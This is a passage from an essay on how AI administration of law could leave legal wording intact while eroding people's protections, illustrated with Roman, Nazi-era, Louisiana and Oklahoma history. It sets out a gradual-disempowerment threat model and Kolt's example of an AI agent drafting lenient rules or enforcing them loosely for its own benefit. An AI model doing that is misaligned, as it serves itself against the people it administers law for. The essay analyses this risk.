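# Legal forms that persist while their substance drifts under AI administration

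## The argument from shared law, and how it could fail without any law being repealed

Law protects people partly through its wording and partly through whoever applies it. A legislature writes a rule, officials and judges decide what it means in particular cases, and over the years their decisions can change substantially while the text stays the same. This matters for research on artificial intelligence (AI) because AI systems now help to draft contracts, court opinions and legislation, and because some people expect human law to keep humans safe once AI systems surpass human abilities.

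That expectation rests on the argument from shared law. AI systems that trade with one another will need some way to fix who owns what, make promises binding and settle disputes. They could invent one, but human law already does all three. Taking property from humans would make property less secure for everybody, since each AI system would have reason to wonder whether it was next. So the AI systems keep the law, and humans keep the rights and property that come with it. The essay *The case for AI property rights* (2026) predicts that even when nobody needs human workers any more, AIs "will be stuck with" the property law they inherited from humans. The legal scholars Salib and Goldstein make a related proposal in *AI Rights for Human Safety*. They would let AIs make contracts, hold property and sue over harms done to them, so that humans and AIs have more to gain from repeated small trades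 than from conflict.

People could end up unprotected even if the prediction comes true in full and no parliament repeals a right, the courts stay open, and every deed stays in its registry. This could happen if the AI systems that draft contracts, prepare judgments and write regulations gradually change what those documents do for the people who rely on them.

### Same wording, different result

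In an invented case, a lease allows the landlord to end the tenancy on "reasonable notice", and nobody has written down how long that is. A human tribunal first sets it at a month, based on how long a person needs to find another apartment and move. Years later, an AI system prepares the tribunal's decisions and a human member signs them. By then most leases in the city are for storage and server space, with AI-run firms on both sides, and tenants of that kind can relocate in minutes. The system looks up the customary notice across all leases and arrives at two weeks. The next decision cites that one and sets three days, and eventually the notice period is an hour. The clause is unchanged, the tribunal has kept its name, and the tenant can still appeal to the same court, where a similar system drafts the judgment. But the tenant no longer has time to find somewhere else to live, even though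 nobody set out to harm tenants.

The example is made up, but vague legal phrases do get their content this way. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) illustrates this with the American rule that government may restrict speech that poses a "clear and present danger". The phrase means very little apart from the facts of the cases in which courts applied it, so whoever decides the next hundred cases also decides much of what the rule is.

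*Legal form* is the wording of a law, contract or title, together with the named institutions and procedures that apply it. In the story, these are the clause, the tribunal and the appeal. *Legal substance* is the outcome people actually get when someone applies the law to their case, which was a month at the start of the story and an hour at the end. *Substantive drift* is a change in legal substance while the legal form stays the same. It can go in either direction, so a move by the tribunal from one month to two would also have been drift, in the tenant's favor. *Adverse drift* is drift that leaves humans with less protection than before. *AI administration* means that AI systems do most of the work of drafting, interpreting and applying law, whether or not a human signs the result.

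Drift can affect more than leases. A statute is a law passed by a legislature, such as a housing act that guarantees every tenant reasonable notice. A regulation is a more detailed rule that a ministry or agency issues under a statute, perhaps on how the landlord must deliver the notice. Precedent consists of earlier court decisions that later courts follow, and a chain of decisions like the tribunal's, each relying on the last, can shift a term's meaning a long way in small steps. Title is legally recognized ownership, and it protects an owner only as far as courts and registries enforce it. Judicial review is a court's power to check whether a statute or official decision is lawful, above all whether it is constitutional, and to set it aside if it is not. A citizen who suspected that an agency had hollowed out a right would normally turn to judicial review, but if the reviewing court relies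 on much the same AI system as the agency, it may well find nothing wrong.

### Repeal, seizure and law-breaking

Legal protection can be lost in more open ways. *The case for AI property rights* points out that forty-nine American states could pass a constitutional amendment withdrawing all rights from Alaskans. That would be repeal, and anyone could read the change in the text. The same essay discusses War Communism, under which the Bolsheviks nationalized industry without compensation and requisitioned the peasants' produce between 1918 and 1921. That was seizure, and the owners knew when it had happened to them. An AI system might also break the law, for example by trading on inside information. The rule would then keep its meaning, and a court that learned of the breach could still enforce it.

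The shared-law argument relies on alarm. According to this argument, AI systems would leave human property alone because an expropriation would frighten every other owner. Drift is a particular problem for the argument because it happens without such an event. If decisions about human tenants shortened the notice period by a few days at a time, hardly anyone else would be frightened.

Critics of the argument have mostly predicted that the laws would be openly replaced. *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, a page on the website If Anyone Builds It, imagines a city whose founding laws give mice most of the property and all of the big decisions, which the mice make by running over a board with options written on it. It predicts that the humans who live there will not put up with this for long, and says to expect "a later city with different laws". That may be right, but the humans might not need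 different laws. Somebody has to write the options on the board and record where the mice stopped, and that person could run the city for human benefit indefinitely under the founding laws.

*How AI Destroys Institutions* (Hartzog and Silbey, 2025) makes the related claim that AI systems erode expertise, short-circuit decisions and isolate people from one another, and are likely to destroy civic institutions as a result. People could see that a court had been ruined in this way, but the court in the lease example still works well, probably faster and more cheaply than before, so an outside observer would have no reason to worry.

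### The closest published accounts

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that humans could lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces people in many small steps, without a coup or a sudden jump in AI capabilities. It argues that governments look after citizens partly because voters can remove them, and perhaps more because they need citizens to pay taxes, staff the police and army, and carry out the laws. Rentier states, which live on oil revenue or similar income, need their citizens less and can therefore be less responsive to them. A state that runs on AI labor and taxes AI profits would be in a similar position toward nearly everyone.

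Kulveit and colleagues describe law as one of the areas where the state depends on people. The letter of a law may be rigid, they observe, but human officials apply it with discretion, which helps keep institutions tied to human needs. A clerk might overlook a late form, or a judge might find a reading that lets a family keep its home. If AI systems replace the clerk and the judge, that tie weakens even though the text of the law stays the same. In the milder future they describe, "Democratic processes might persist formally but become less meaningful". Politicians still vote, but they ask AI systems what legislation to pass, how to word it and "what the law even is". In the harsher one, AI systems draft and interpret rules in ways that suit machines, until citizens cannot navigate the law without AI assistance.

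This comes close to describing adverse drift, but only in outline. The paper concentrates on the economy, culture and states, and mentions law as a further domain for which "analogous arguments could be made". It calls a large AI role in legislating and judging "conceivable", but gives no case in which replacing human officials changed outcomes while the rule stayed the same.

The argument also has a gap. When Kulveit and colleagues discuss law, they focus mostly on people losing the ability to understand the rules or take part in making them. That would be a loss in itself, but many people today cannot read a tax code and are still taxed fairly. To conclude that law humans cannot understand would fail them, one must also assume that human discretion has, on balance, protected people. That discretion has also allowed bribery and prejudice, and Kulveit and colleagues themselves expect less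 low-level corruption from AI-run government. Their comparison with rentier states does give a reason to think the change would hurt citizens, since a state that needs its citizens less has less to lose by neglecting them. They leave open how strongly that incentive would affect an ordinary court deciding a dispute about rent.

In *Superintelligence and Law*, a work of legal scholarship, Kolt (2026) asks what happens to law as AI agents (AI systems that pursue goals over time with little supervision) take on three roles in it. They become subjects of law, in practice if not in doctrine, because their actions either comply with the rules or break them. An agent that scrapes websites for a start-up may be violating the sites' terms of service whether or not any court regards it as a legal person. They become consumers of law when they use it for their own tasks, for example by buying market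 data under a contract and seeking a refund if the seller fails to deliver. They become producers and enforcers of law when they write, interpret and administer it. Kolt cites cases where AI has already been used in this kind of work, including a Brazilian municipality that used it to draft legislation in 2023 and American federal judges who have used its output to research and formulate opinions.

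The shared-law argument relies on AI agents being consumers of law who want contracts and courts to keep working. But the same agents, or others built on the same models, may also help produce that law. In Kolt's example, an agent with influence over cryptocurrency rules might draft more lenient ones, or enforce the existing ones less strictly, to make its own transactions easier. A journalist or an opposition party could find lenient drafting in the text of the rules, but lenient enforcement leaves that text unchanged.

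Stricter enforcement can change legal substance just as much. Authorities today catch only some offenses, and people have arranged their lives around this. Kolt describes AI agents that could detect and penalize even the most minor infraction, and worries that this would end civil disobedience and punish people before they could challenge a bad law in court. A traffic rule that had cost most drivers nothing would become a steady expense, even if no one had reinterpreted it. In 1910, the jurist Roscoe Pound distinguished "law in books" from "law in action", which is close to the distinction between form and substance. Kolt expects AI agents to reshape both.

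Kolt calls the overall danger "legal disempowerment", a process in which law and AI agents keep shaping each other until humans can no longer take part in the legal system as agents in their own right. Kolt offers the corporation as a precedent. Law recognized corporations, they grew powerful, and they then shaped law toward their own ends, some of them antisocial. The analogy makes the danger easier to believe in, though corporations have also spent two centuries under laws that humans wrote and sometimes tightened. Kolt describes the account of the three roles as part description and part speculation. The descriptive part establishes that AI systems contribute to legal texts, but not that anyone gets a worse result. Kolt also doesn't treat the outcome as settled, since humans and AI agents might remake the law together in a way that strengthens human agency. The passage on legal disempowerment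 explains the idea by quoting Kulveit and colleagues, so the two works amount to one argument in two settings, and their agreement adds little evidence.

### Who steers the change

Drift itself is ordinary. *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity* (2026) explains that lawyers in civil-law countries, whose systems rest on codes, speak of "constitutional mutation" when the operative meaning of a clause changes but its text does not. Common-law courts, which build on precedent, make similar changes by overruling an old decision or by distinguishing it, which means finding that the new case differs in a relevant way.

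The change has not always favored the same side either, so an observer who knew only that the law was changing could not have predicted who would benefit. Thompson (2026), in *Hyperlaw*, recalls that the law on railroad and industrial accidents once held businesses liable for the harm their activities caused, but later held them liable only if they had failed to take reasonable care, which helped railroads. In the twentieth century, when buyers could seldom prove carelessness somewhere in a long supply chain, the law on defective products moved back toward strict liability, to the benefit of consumers.

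*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) counts this flexibility as a strength. It proposes designing AI systems to follow law, a standard that updates "automatically" as legislatures amend statutes and lawyers apply accepted methods of interpretation. Public debate about what laws do in practice also informs the updates. This is reassuring as long as humans do the updating. Once AI systems supply much of the interpretation, a system that faithfully obeys the law is obeying a standard that other AI systems are changing. Kolt acknowledges this problem in *Superintelligence and Law* and calls the approach "dizzyingly circular".

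The law may also change faster. Thompson reasons that AI makes lawsuits cheaper, that cheaper lawsuits settle less often, and that each additional case reaching a court is another chance to alter precedent. Liability rules that took decades to adapt to the railroad might adapt to driverless cars in ten years or less. The effect is clearest for accidents and other disputes between strangers. When the parties have a contract, AI may also help them write a more complete one and stay out of court, and courts facing many more cases could raise their fees. If the law does change faster, people will have less time to notice where a line of decisions is heading.

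Something like steering is already visible on a small scale. In *AI & Law Stuff*, Charlotin (2026) describes uncertainty in France over whether the Council of State or the Constitutional Council has the power to review a budget adopted by government ordinance, which would be unprecedented. Much of the scholarly debate is behind paywalls, but the eminent jurist Denys de Béchillon argued for the Council of State in a free blog post. When Charlotin asked AI models the question, they tended to answer "the Council of State" and to rely mainly on that post. Some, especially when asked in French, added that the matter was open. Most also cited a post that reached the opposite conclusion, but seldom made much use of it.

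These were one writer's informal trials, and de Béchillon may only have published an opinion. Still, they closely resemble the scene in *Gradual Disempowerment* where a politician asks an AI system what the law is. The question here was which body may check the government, and the answer depended heavily on whose writing about it a machine could read for free.

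## How law has changed while its wording stayed the same

De Béchillon's blog post was an expert's opinion with no official force, and for several centuries Roman law grew out of opinions of that kind. The Romans had a written code, the Twelve Tables of about 450 BC, and learned citizens answered questions about it for clients and students. The English legal historian Henry Maine wrote in *Ancient Law* (1861) that these jurists professed the greatest respect for the code and claimed only to explain it. In practice, they combined passages and reasoned about imaginary cases until they had a large body of rules that the code's compilers had never thought of. The answers of famous jurists regularly overrode the text, although nobody would admit that a jurist's answer could do so.

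Maine uses the term "legal fiction" for any assumption that hides a change in a rule whose wording has stayed the same. The old rule becomes "a mere shell", he writes, and a new one operates underneath it. Lawyers normally use the term more narrowly, for a false statement that a court has agreed not to question. The English court of Queen's Bench, for example, took over disputes that belonged to another court by letting plaintiffs allege that the defendant was already in the custody of the king's marshal.

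He thought English judges did much the same with precedent. While lawyers argue a case, everyone in court assumes that existing law already covers it, but once the judge has decided, they agree that the decision has changed the law. Nobody writes out the full rule that the precedents add up to, so a change in that rule is "not easily detected unless it is violent and glaring".

Maine thought legal fictions were useful in early societies because they let people who distrusted open reform improve their laws. He objected mainly that fictions made the law harder to understand and organize, since lawyers could disagree about whether to classify the working rule under its true heading or its apparent one. He also credited some of the quality of Roman law to competition among the jurists, whose authority depended on their reputations and whose rise and fall the public followed closely. A jurist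 whose answers seemed unreasonable would presumably have lost clients to another.

### Why wording leaves room for choice

In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), the English philosopher H. L. A. Hart explains why careful drafting cannot prevent such changes. Suppose a city bans vehicles from a park. The ban plainly covers cars and buses, but it is unclear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates or a child's electric car. The drafters wanted a quiet park but never considered how much quiet to give up for children's games, so whoever applies the rule has to decide. Hart calls this feature of rules their open texture. Rules of interpretation don't remove it, because they also consist of general words.

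Some standards consist almost entirely of open texture. Legislators who require a "fair rate" or "reasonable care" know that they cannot foresee the cases, so they leave an agency or court to work out what the words demand. "Reasonable notice" in a lease is another such standard. On Hart's account, an official who meets a doubtful case asks whether it sufficiently resembles the plain ones, then adds it to the line of decided cases. When most leases are for server space, a server lease becomes the plain case against which an official compares a family's doubtful apartment lease. This suggests how the invented tribunal could have reached a notice period of one hour without bad faith.

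Formalism, which means deciding by the stated rule alone without weighing fairness or sympathy, is only a partial remedy. It limits what a biased or careless official can do with a rule, but it cannot keep legal substance constant, because a rule with a fixed meaning can still have new effects when the world changes. Hart considered formalism a vice because it settles future disputes "in the dark", applying a rule to everything that shares certain features with the plain cases, whatever the consequences.

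The American legal philosopher Lon Fuller doubted that a rule's wording settles even the cases that seem plain. He asked what Hart would say about a group of patriots who wanted to mount a military truck in the park as a war memorial. The truck is certainly a vehicle, but most people would want to know the purpose of the ban on vehicles before applying it. If Fuller is right, officials have some choice in every case, and a rule's wording keeps its meaning fixed only as long as they agree about its purpose.

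### Law that only officials accept

In "The Foundations of a Legal System", another chapter of his book, Hart gives two conditions for a society to have law. People must generally obey the valid rules. Officials must accept shared standards for identifying, changing and applying those rules, and must criticize one another for departing from the standards. Ordinary citizens need not accept the rules or the standards, and may obey out of fear or habit, with little idea of how the system works. Hart admits that a society where only officials accepted the law "might be deplorably sheeplike" and that "the sheep might end in the slaughter-house", but he sees little reason to deny that it would have a legal system.

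Hart's officials were human, and it is debatable whether an AI system could accept a standard in his sense or only conform to one. The shared-law argument has a problem either way. Even if AI systems identified valid rules consistently, corrected one another's mistakes and kept the legal system in excellent order for their own dealings, that system could still be disastrous for humans who merely obeyed it.

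Hart also describes how British colonies became independent. A colony's constitution often began as a statute that the Parliament in Westminster could amend or repeal. Years later that statute might still be the text of the constitution, but local courts no longer recognized Westminster's power to change it. The constitution now had authority because local officials accepted it. British officials could still believe that Britain was in charge, since the courts in London might not recognize the break. A human legislature whose statutes only AI systems apply could end up in a similar position.

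Fuller required more of a legal system than Hart did. In *The Morality of Law* (1964), he tells of a king named Rex who fails to make law in eight ways, including keeping his rules secret, making them contradictory and changing them too often. The eighth is a mismatch between the announced rules and how officials administer them. Fuller had argued earlier, in *Positivism and Fidelity to Law* (1958), that legal systems exist by degrees, and that a dictatorship with a "tinsel of legal form" can decline until it no longer counts as a legal system.

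Fuller thought that even a selfish ruler had a reason to avoid such failures. His example is a monarch who forgets his commands, and so punishes the people who followed them and rewards those who did not. This monarch will never get what he wants, because his subjects cannot act on what he says. The reasoning works when a ruler depends on his subjects' actions. If AI systems did most of the work in an economy, the rules would have to guide those systems reliably, and guiding humans would matter less.

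The test of whether conduct matches announced rules also has a gap. The lease tribunal published its decisions and followed the latest one each time, so its conduct always matched the law as declared. A fall from a month to an hour within a year or two might violate Fuller's rule against frequent change, but the same fall spread over twenty years probably would not.

### Policy drift, conversion and layering

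In *The Institutions of Private Law and Their Social Functions*, first published in German in 1904, the Austrian jurist and politician Karl Renner was interested in changes that involve no reinterpretation. He points out that the law treats a loan as the same relationship between two people whether the lender is charitable or extortionate. A landowner has the same right whether he plants corn or leaves the field bare. Lawyers study how people acquire rights, lose them and defend them in court, and leave the everyday use of rights to economists, so a lawyer could follow a country's property law through a century of upheaval and see no change in it.

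Renner thought the law of nineteenth-century Europe had largely kept its wording while its effects changed. *Karl Renner and (Intellectual) Property* (Larsson, 2014) quotes him on the great civil codes: "There has been no change of norms." The economy under those norms had changed almost completely. Owning a workshop had once let a craftsman work for himself, but owning a factory let one person command hundreds of others who owned no tools. The later separation of ownership from control in large companies changed the effect of the same norm again. Larsson finds a similar process in copyright. The exclusive right to make copies did not restrict the reader of a printed book, but a computer copies a work to display it, so the same right now applies to ordinary reading.

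Political scientists call it policy drift when changing circumstances give an unchanged rule different effects. It is one kind of substantive drift, which also includes changes that officials make themselves. Jacob Hacker (2004), in *Privatizing Risk without Privatizing the Welfare State*, used the idea to explain why Americans had become less secure although most of their social programs had survived decades of attempts to cut them. Jobs and families had changed, and the programs no longer covered the main risks. Opponents could weaken the programs by blocking updates, without repealing anything. The federal minimum wage is a simple example of drift. Congress set it at $7.25 an hour from 2009 and had not raised it by 2025, when consumer prices were about 50 percent higher.

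In *Beyond Continuity*, Wolfgang Streeck and Kathleen Thelen (2005) describe other ways a rule's effect can change while its wording stays the same. In conversion, those who apply the rule turn it to a new purpose, as Queen's Bench did when it used its authority over prisoners to hear ordinary debt claims. Companies can also do this when courts begin to treat their internal compliance routines as the standard for obeying the law. In layering, new rules appear beside an old one until the new rules decide most cases. For example, a government might leave the state pension unchanged but subsidize private accounts until they matter more. An attentive reader can find layering in the added text, but conversion is visible only in the decisions.

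In *Explaining Institutional Change* (2010), James Mahoney and Kathleen Thelen try to predict how a rule will change based on whether its defenders can block formal changes and how much discretion officials have in applying it. If the defenders can block formal changes, Mahoney and Thelen expect layering when discretion is narrow and policy drift when it is wide, because officials can then let the rule lapse by neglect. If the defenders are weak, Mahoney and Thelen expect conversion when discretion is wide and replacement of the rule when it is narrow.

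The shared-law argument holds that AI systems would strongly defend the existing property rules, since open changes would alarm them. The uncomfortable implication of Mahoney and Thelen's scheme is that pressure for change would then come out as layering or policy drift. The scheme generalizes from human politics, and historical cases are messier than its categories, so it is a reason to look for layering and drift, not a forecast of them.

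### Rome under Augustus

In 27 BC Octavian, who had won the civil wars, announced that he was returning the state to the Senate and people of Rome. The Senate gave him the name Augustus. Consuls continued to take office every January, the Senate met and the assemblies voted. Over the next few years, Augustus acquired powers that had belonged to separate officials. From 23 BC he held the powers of a tribune, including a veto, without being a tribune, and a military command that outranked the provincial governors. In his account of his career, he claimed to have had more influence than his colleagues in each office but no more official power. This was nearly true of each office on its own, but together his powers made him a monarch, even though the republic's institutions remained in place.

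The historian Tacitus, writing in the *Annals* about a century after Augustus, remarks that the officials' titles stayed the same. Senators could see what was happening, but he says that those who went along with it won wealth and promotion. Augustus ruled for forty years, and Tacitus asks how many people still alive at the end had seen the republic. Most Romans by then had known no other government.

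Who lost by the change is less clear. Ronald Syme, in *The Roman Revolution* (1939), treats the rise of Augustus as the capture of the state by a party, but he also thought that a small group of noble families had run the republic behind a constitutional front. Tacitus concedes that the provinces did not mind the new order, since republican law had given them little help against greedy governors. The change was adverse drift for senators and voters in Rome, but it may have left many provincials better protected.

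According to Maine, Augustus also changed who could interpret the law by restricting the right to give binding legal opinions to a few leading jurists. The code's text and the practice of consulting jurists continued, but the restriction ended the open competition that Maine had admired.

After guards murdered the emperor Caligula in AD 41, the Senate met and discussed restoring the republic. Senators still filled all the republic's offices, but the palace guard had proclaimed Caligula's uncle Claudius emperor. The Senate had no comparable force and gave way within days, and nobody ever restored the republic. The consulship survived for another five centuries, until Justinian stopped appointing consuls.

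### The German Civil Code after 1933

The German Civil Code took effect in 1900 and contains several broad clauses. One makes contracts void if they offend good morals, and another requires people to perform their obligations in good faith. After Hitler took power, the government planned to replace the code with a "people's code" but never finished it. Some parts of the Civil Code, including marriage law, moved into new statutes in 1938, but most of the rest kept its wording. Bernd Rüthers, in *Die unbegrenzte Auslegung* ("Unlimited Interpretation", 1968), showed how judges and law professors changed the code's effect through interpretation. In 1933 the legal theorist Carl Schmitt was already instructing judges to read the broad clauses in line with National Socialist principles.

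Judges also reinterpreted wording outside the broad clauses. The code let a spouse annul a marriage over a serious mistake about the other's personal qualities, and courts began to accept being Jewish as such a quality. In 1936 the Reichsgericht, the highest civil court, heard a dispute over a film company's contract with the Jewish director Erik Charell. The company could withdraw if illness, death or a similar cause kept Charell from working, and the court decided that the exclusion of Jews from the profession was a similar cause. In September 1938 a Berlin district court ruled that the statute protecting tenants from eviction did not protect Jews, although the statute contained no such exception. The government did not enact one until April 1939.

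A Jewish tenant was plainly a tenant, so the Berlin court was overriding a clear case rather than settling a doubtful one, the kind in which Hart thought officials had a choice. It could do so because other officials no longer criticized this as a lapse.

These changes took about five years. Most of the judges responsible had been in office before Hitler, although a law of April 1933 had removed their Jewish and politically suspect colleagues. The judges hid very little. Law journals printed their decisions and professors defended them. The people who lost their homes and contracts knew what had happened to them.

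Gustav Radbruch, a former justice minister, argued in 1946 that German judges had been defenseless against Nazi statutes because they had been trained to believe that a law is a law. Rüthers's evidence suggests nearly the opposite for private law. Judges who stuck to the wording of the tenancy statute would have protected Jewish tenants for several more months, and a formalist reading of Charell's contract might have helped him too. But formalism would also have required those judges to apply the exception of April 1939.

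Creative interpretation had helped people a decade earlier. During the hyperinflation of 1923, debtors could pay off a mortgage with worthless banknotes because the law treated one mark as equal to another. That November, the Reichsgericht used the good-faith clause to let creditors demand more. Schmitt wanted judges to fill this clause, among others, with Nazi doctrine.

Reinterpretation accounts for only a small part of what German Jews suffered. The Nuremberg Laws of 1935 openly took away their citizenship, and terror caused much of their other suffering. Fuller describes a regime that ignored legal form whenever convenient. After the Nazi leadership killed more than seventy party members in the summer of 1934, Hitler had his cabinet pass a law declaring the killings lawful, and rumors later spread of secret statutes authorizing murder in the camps.

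The episode ended because foreign armies defeated Germany. The Allies repealed the main Nazi statutes, but the Civil Code stayed in force and again protected everyone. Many of the same judges returned to apply it. According to Fuller, the courts would have caused chaos by cancelling twelve years of legal acts, but enforcing all of them would have carried Nazi injustice into the new state.

### The Fifteenth Amendment in Louisiana

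Since 1870 the Fifteenth Amendment to the US Constitution has forbidden states to deny anyone the vote "on account of race, color, or previous condition of servitude". Its wording has never changed, but for much of its first century it did almost nothing for Black citizens in the South.

Louisiana's records show this in unusual detail, and Judge Wisdom set out much of the history in the federal court decision *United States v. State of Louisiana* (1963). In 1888 the state had slightly more Black registered voters than white ones. Ten years later it held a constitutional convention, whose delegates knew they could not exclude Black voters by name. They required voters to be able to read and write or to own property worth $300, but exempted any man entitled to vote at the start of 1867, along with his sons and grandsons. Hardly any Black men in Louisiana could vote then. The rules did not mention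 race, and according to the Louisiana reference work 64 Parishes, 111 Black men managed to register under the "grandfather clause" by declaring that their fathers were white voters.

Most of the collapse in registration happened before the convention that is usually blamed for it. *The Louisiana Story*, an article on a later hearing about voting rights, gives a count taken on January 1, 1898, a month before the delegates met. The count shows that nine in ten Black voters had disappeared from the rolls within a year. The legislature had tightened the rules for registration and voting in 1896. White registration fell by more than half over the same year but had largely recovered by 1900. The figure for 1904 comes from the Center for History and New Media's *One Vote Less*, which also puts Black registration in 1896 at more than 130,000.

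| Date | Black registered voters | White registered voters | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1888 | 127,923 | 126,884 | Wisdom |
| January 1897 | 130,344 | 164,088 | Wisdom |
| January 1898 | 12,902 | 74,133 | *The Louisiana Story* |
| March 1900 | 5,320 | 125,437 | Wisdom |
| 1904 | 1,342 | not given | Center for History and New Media |
| 1910 | 730 | not given | Wisdom |

This was layering, and its purpose was plain at the time. The convention's president asked the delegates, "doesn't it stop the negro from voting"? The Equal Justice Initiative, a civil rights organization, quotes another leading delegate, who praised a related provision on juries for securing white supremacy "to the extent to which it could be legally and Constitutionally done". Federal judges could read such speeches, but in *Williams v. Mississippi* (1898) the Supreme Court upheld similar rules because they did not discriminate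 on their face. In *Giles v. Harris* (1903) it refused to order the registration of Black voters in Alabama and advised them to seek relief from the political branches, even though they had no vote in the elections for those branches.

After the Supreme Court struck down Oklahoma's grandfather clause in 1915, Louisiana needed a substitute for its own. The committee that wrote it in 1921 met in secret and kept no minutes. It chose a test that the convention of 1898 had rejected as fraudulent, which required applicants to give a "reasonable interpretation" of any section of the state or federal constitution. The registrar picked the section and judged the answer. An applicant might have to explain a passage on writs of mandamus and certiorari, or the natural right to worship God according to one's conscience. Unlike the property rule, this test had no fixed, measurable content, so the outcome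 depended on the registrar. The political scientists Cubbison and White studied registration data going back to the end of Reconstruction and found that the test reduced Black registration in the parishes that applied it.

Violence also contributed, alongside the written rules. Wisdom describes years of violence and disorder from 1864 to 1876, including the killing of fifty-nine Black people at Colfax in 1873 and the armed men who policed the election of 1876. Black citizens kept voting for another twenty years, but force had helped bring to power the party whose lawyers later shut them out. Armed men also backed the legal changes in Rome and Germany, and in all these cases powerful people wanted the result. The minimum wage lost value without any violence, but that was a much smaller loss. History therefore offers good evidence that legal forms can survive the removal of basic protections,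 but much weaker evidence that drift alone can remove those protections when nobody is trying to remove them.

### How dormant rights came back

Old wording can also help restore a right. Congress could pass the Voting Rights Act in 1965 without a new constitutional amendment because the Fifteenth had given it the power to enforce the right to vote since 1870. The act suspended literacy and interpretation tests in much of the South, sent federal examiners to register voters where local officials would not, and made the covered states seek federal approval for new voting rules. The US Commission on Civil Rights estimated that Black registration in Mississippi rose from about 7 percent of those eligible to about 60 percent by 1967. In Louisiana it rose from about 32 to 59 percent.

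The survival of the Fifteenth Amendment is strong evidence that empty forms are worth keeping. If Southern politicians had been able to repeal it in 1900, its supporters would have needed two-thirds of both houses of Congress and three-quarters of the states to restore it. But a man who was twenty-one when Louisiana adopted its 1898 constitution, which kept most Black citizens from voting, would have been eighty-eight when Congress passed the Voting Rights Act of 1965.

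The amendment had been equally available in 1903, but by 1965 the people around it had changed. Black Southerners had organized, marched and gone to jail, and television viewers had watched the police beat marchers at Selma. Millions of Black citizens had moved north, where politicians needed their votes. The federal government also had lawyers, judges and examiners whom Louisiana did not appoint. In a lawsuit brought by the United States, Judge Wisdom found the interpretation test unconstitutional both "as written and as administered". The examiners probably mattered most. Registration had risen slowly under the civil rights acts of 1957 and 1960, which relied mainly on lawsuits against registrars. It rose quickly once federal examiners could register voters themselves.

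In *McGirt v. Oklahoma* (2020), the Supreme Court revived a right that had been dormant for even longer. Treaties of the 1830s had promised the Creek Nation a reservation in what is now eastern Oklahoma. Congress later divided much of the land among individual owners and made Oklahoma a state in 1907, and nearly everyone then acted as though the reservation was gone. State courts tried Creek defendants for serious crimes that federal law reserved for federal courts. Jimcy McGirt, a member of the Seminole Nation whom the state had convicted of crimes on that land, argued that Congress had never abolished the reservation. The Court agreed by five votes to four. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote that officials cannot amend a law by breaking it, however long they do so. For purposes of criminal law, about three million acres, including most of Tulsa, were still a Creek reservation, although no private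 owner lost title.

*McGirt* shows that a formalist judge can protect a forgotten right. Gorsuch looked for words abolishing the reservation and found none. The dissenters gave more weight to history and to what everyone had long assumed, and warned that the state might have to reopen convictions. An AI system that read statutes literally and ignored custom might well have sided with Gorsuch, perhaps decades earlier if someone had asked. Such a system could also compare thousands of decisions with the text they claimed to apply, which the lawyers Maine described never managed to do.

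Revived rights can also shrink again. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, who had voted with Gorsuch, died two months after the decision. Her successor joined the majority in *Oklahoma v. Castro-Huerta* (2022), when the Court ruled, again by five to four, that the state could prosecute non-Indians for crimes against Indians on the same land. The Voting Rights Act lost much of its force in *Shelby County v. Holder* (2013), when the Court struck down the formula that determined which states needed approval for new voting rules. The approval requirement is still in the statute, but it now applies to almost no one.

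Restoring a lapsed right has thus depended on outsiders with both the power and a reason to overrule the officials who let it lapse. Black Louisianans found such people in the federal government, German Jews who survived found them in the Allied armies, and the Roman Senate had nobody. In principle the outsider could be an AI system, and a court could send doubtful cases to one from a different developer or one trained only on older decisions. That would not help much under a legal monoculture, in which many legal tasks depend on systems built on the same few AI models. Those systems would share errors and leanings, so a second system would be likely to repeat the first one's mistakes on appeal.

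The reason to act is harder to replace. Congress acted in 1965 partly because it needed the votes and cooperation of people demanding change. Kulveit and colleagues expect humans to lose this kind of leverage as AI takes over their work. Developers could build AI officials that restored human rights without human pressure, but those officials would have to stay willing to do so for as long as a right might go unenforced, which was sixty-seven years in Louisiana and more than a century in Oklahoma.

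## Contracts drafted and interpreted by AI

The voters of Louisiana and the Creek Nation relied on rights that governments had written down. Many of the rules people meet in daily life come instead from contracts, which the parties write together or one party writes for both. Contract law determines only when a promise binds, how a court should read it, and what the injured side can claim if the other breaks it. AI systems can now do much of the work of writing and applying contracts, from the first draft to the award that ends a dispute, so people's contractual rights could change a great deal while contract law stays the same.

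### Standard terms as private rule-making

According to Adams Drafting's *The Form Is Copy-and-Pasted, and So Is Everything Else*, a post on a website about contract drafting, any contract is "overwhelmingly likely" to be largely or entirely copied and pasted. An AI system can write a lease from a few lines of instruction, or check the other side's draft against a company's preferred terms. Lawyers still read the result in a large deal, but once a company lawyer approves the template for a consumer contract, almost nobody reads it again. Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen reported in 2014 that only one or two in a thousand shoppers on ninety software sellers' websites opened the license agreement.

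A company that writes such terms is in effect making rules. A social network with two billion users binds more people through its terms of service than any state does through its statutes, and it can amend those terms without a vote. These private rules also displace the default rules of contract law, which apply unless the parties agree otherwise. In most American states, for instance, a merchant who sells goods implicitly promises that they are fit for ordinary use, and a disappointed buyer can sue. The seller can remove the promise with a prominent disclaimer and use an arbitration clause to keep disputes out of court.

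The scholar Boyack argues that clauses like these add nothing to the transaction and only reduce the customer's default rights, according to a review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship. Defenders of standard terms reply that customers get lower prices in return, though Boyack says nobody has proved this. European consumer law voids some of the harsher terms. Where no such law applies, the result is layering, because the standard forms decide most cases.

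### The pari passu clause

Lawyers can keep copying a clause without agreeing on what it means, as they have with sovereign bonds, which states issue to borrow money. For decades most of these bonds have included a promise that they will rank *pari passu*, Latin for "in equal step", with the state's other debts. When a company goes bankrupt, creditors of equal rank share whatever is left. But a state cannot go bankrupt, and lawyers disagreed about what the promise gave its creditors. Most thought it only barred the state from giving other debts legal priority. On a more aggressive reading, the state could not pay some bondholders without paying the others proportionately.

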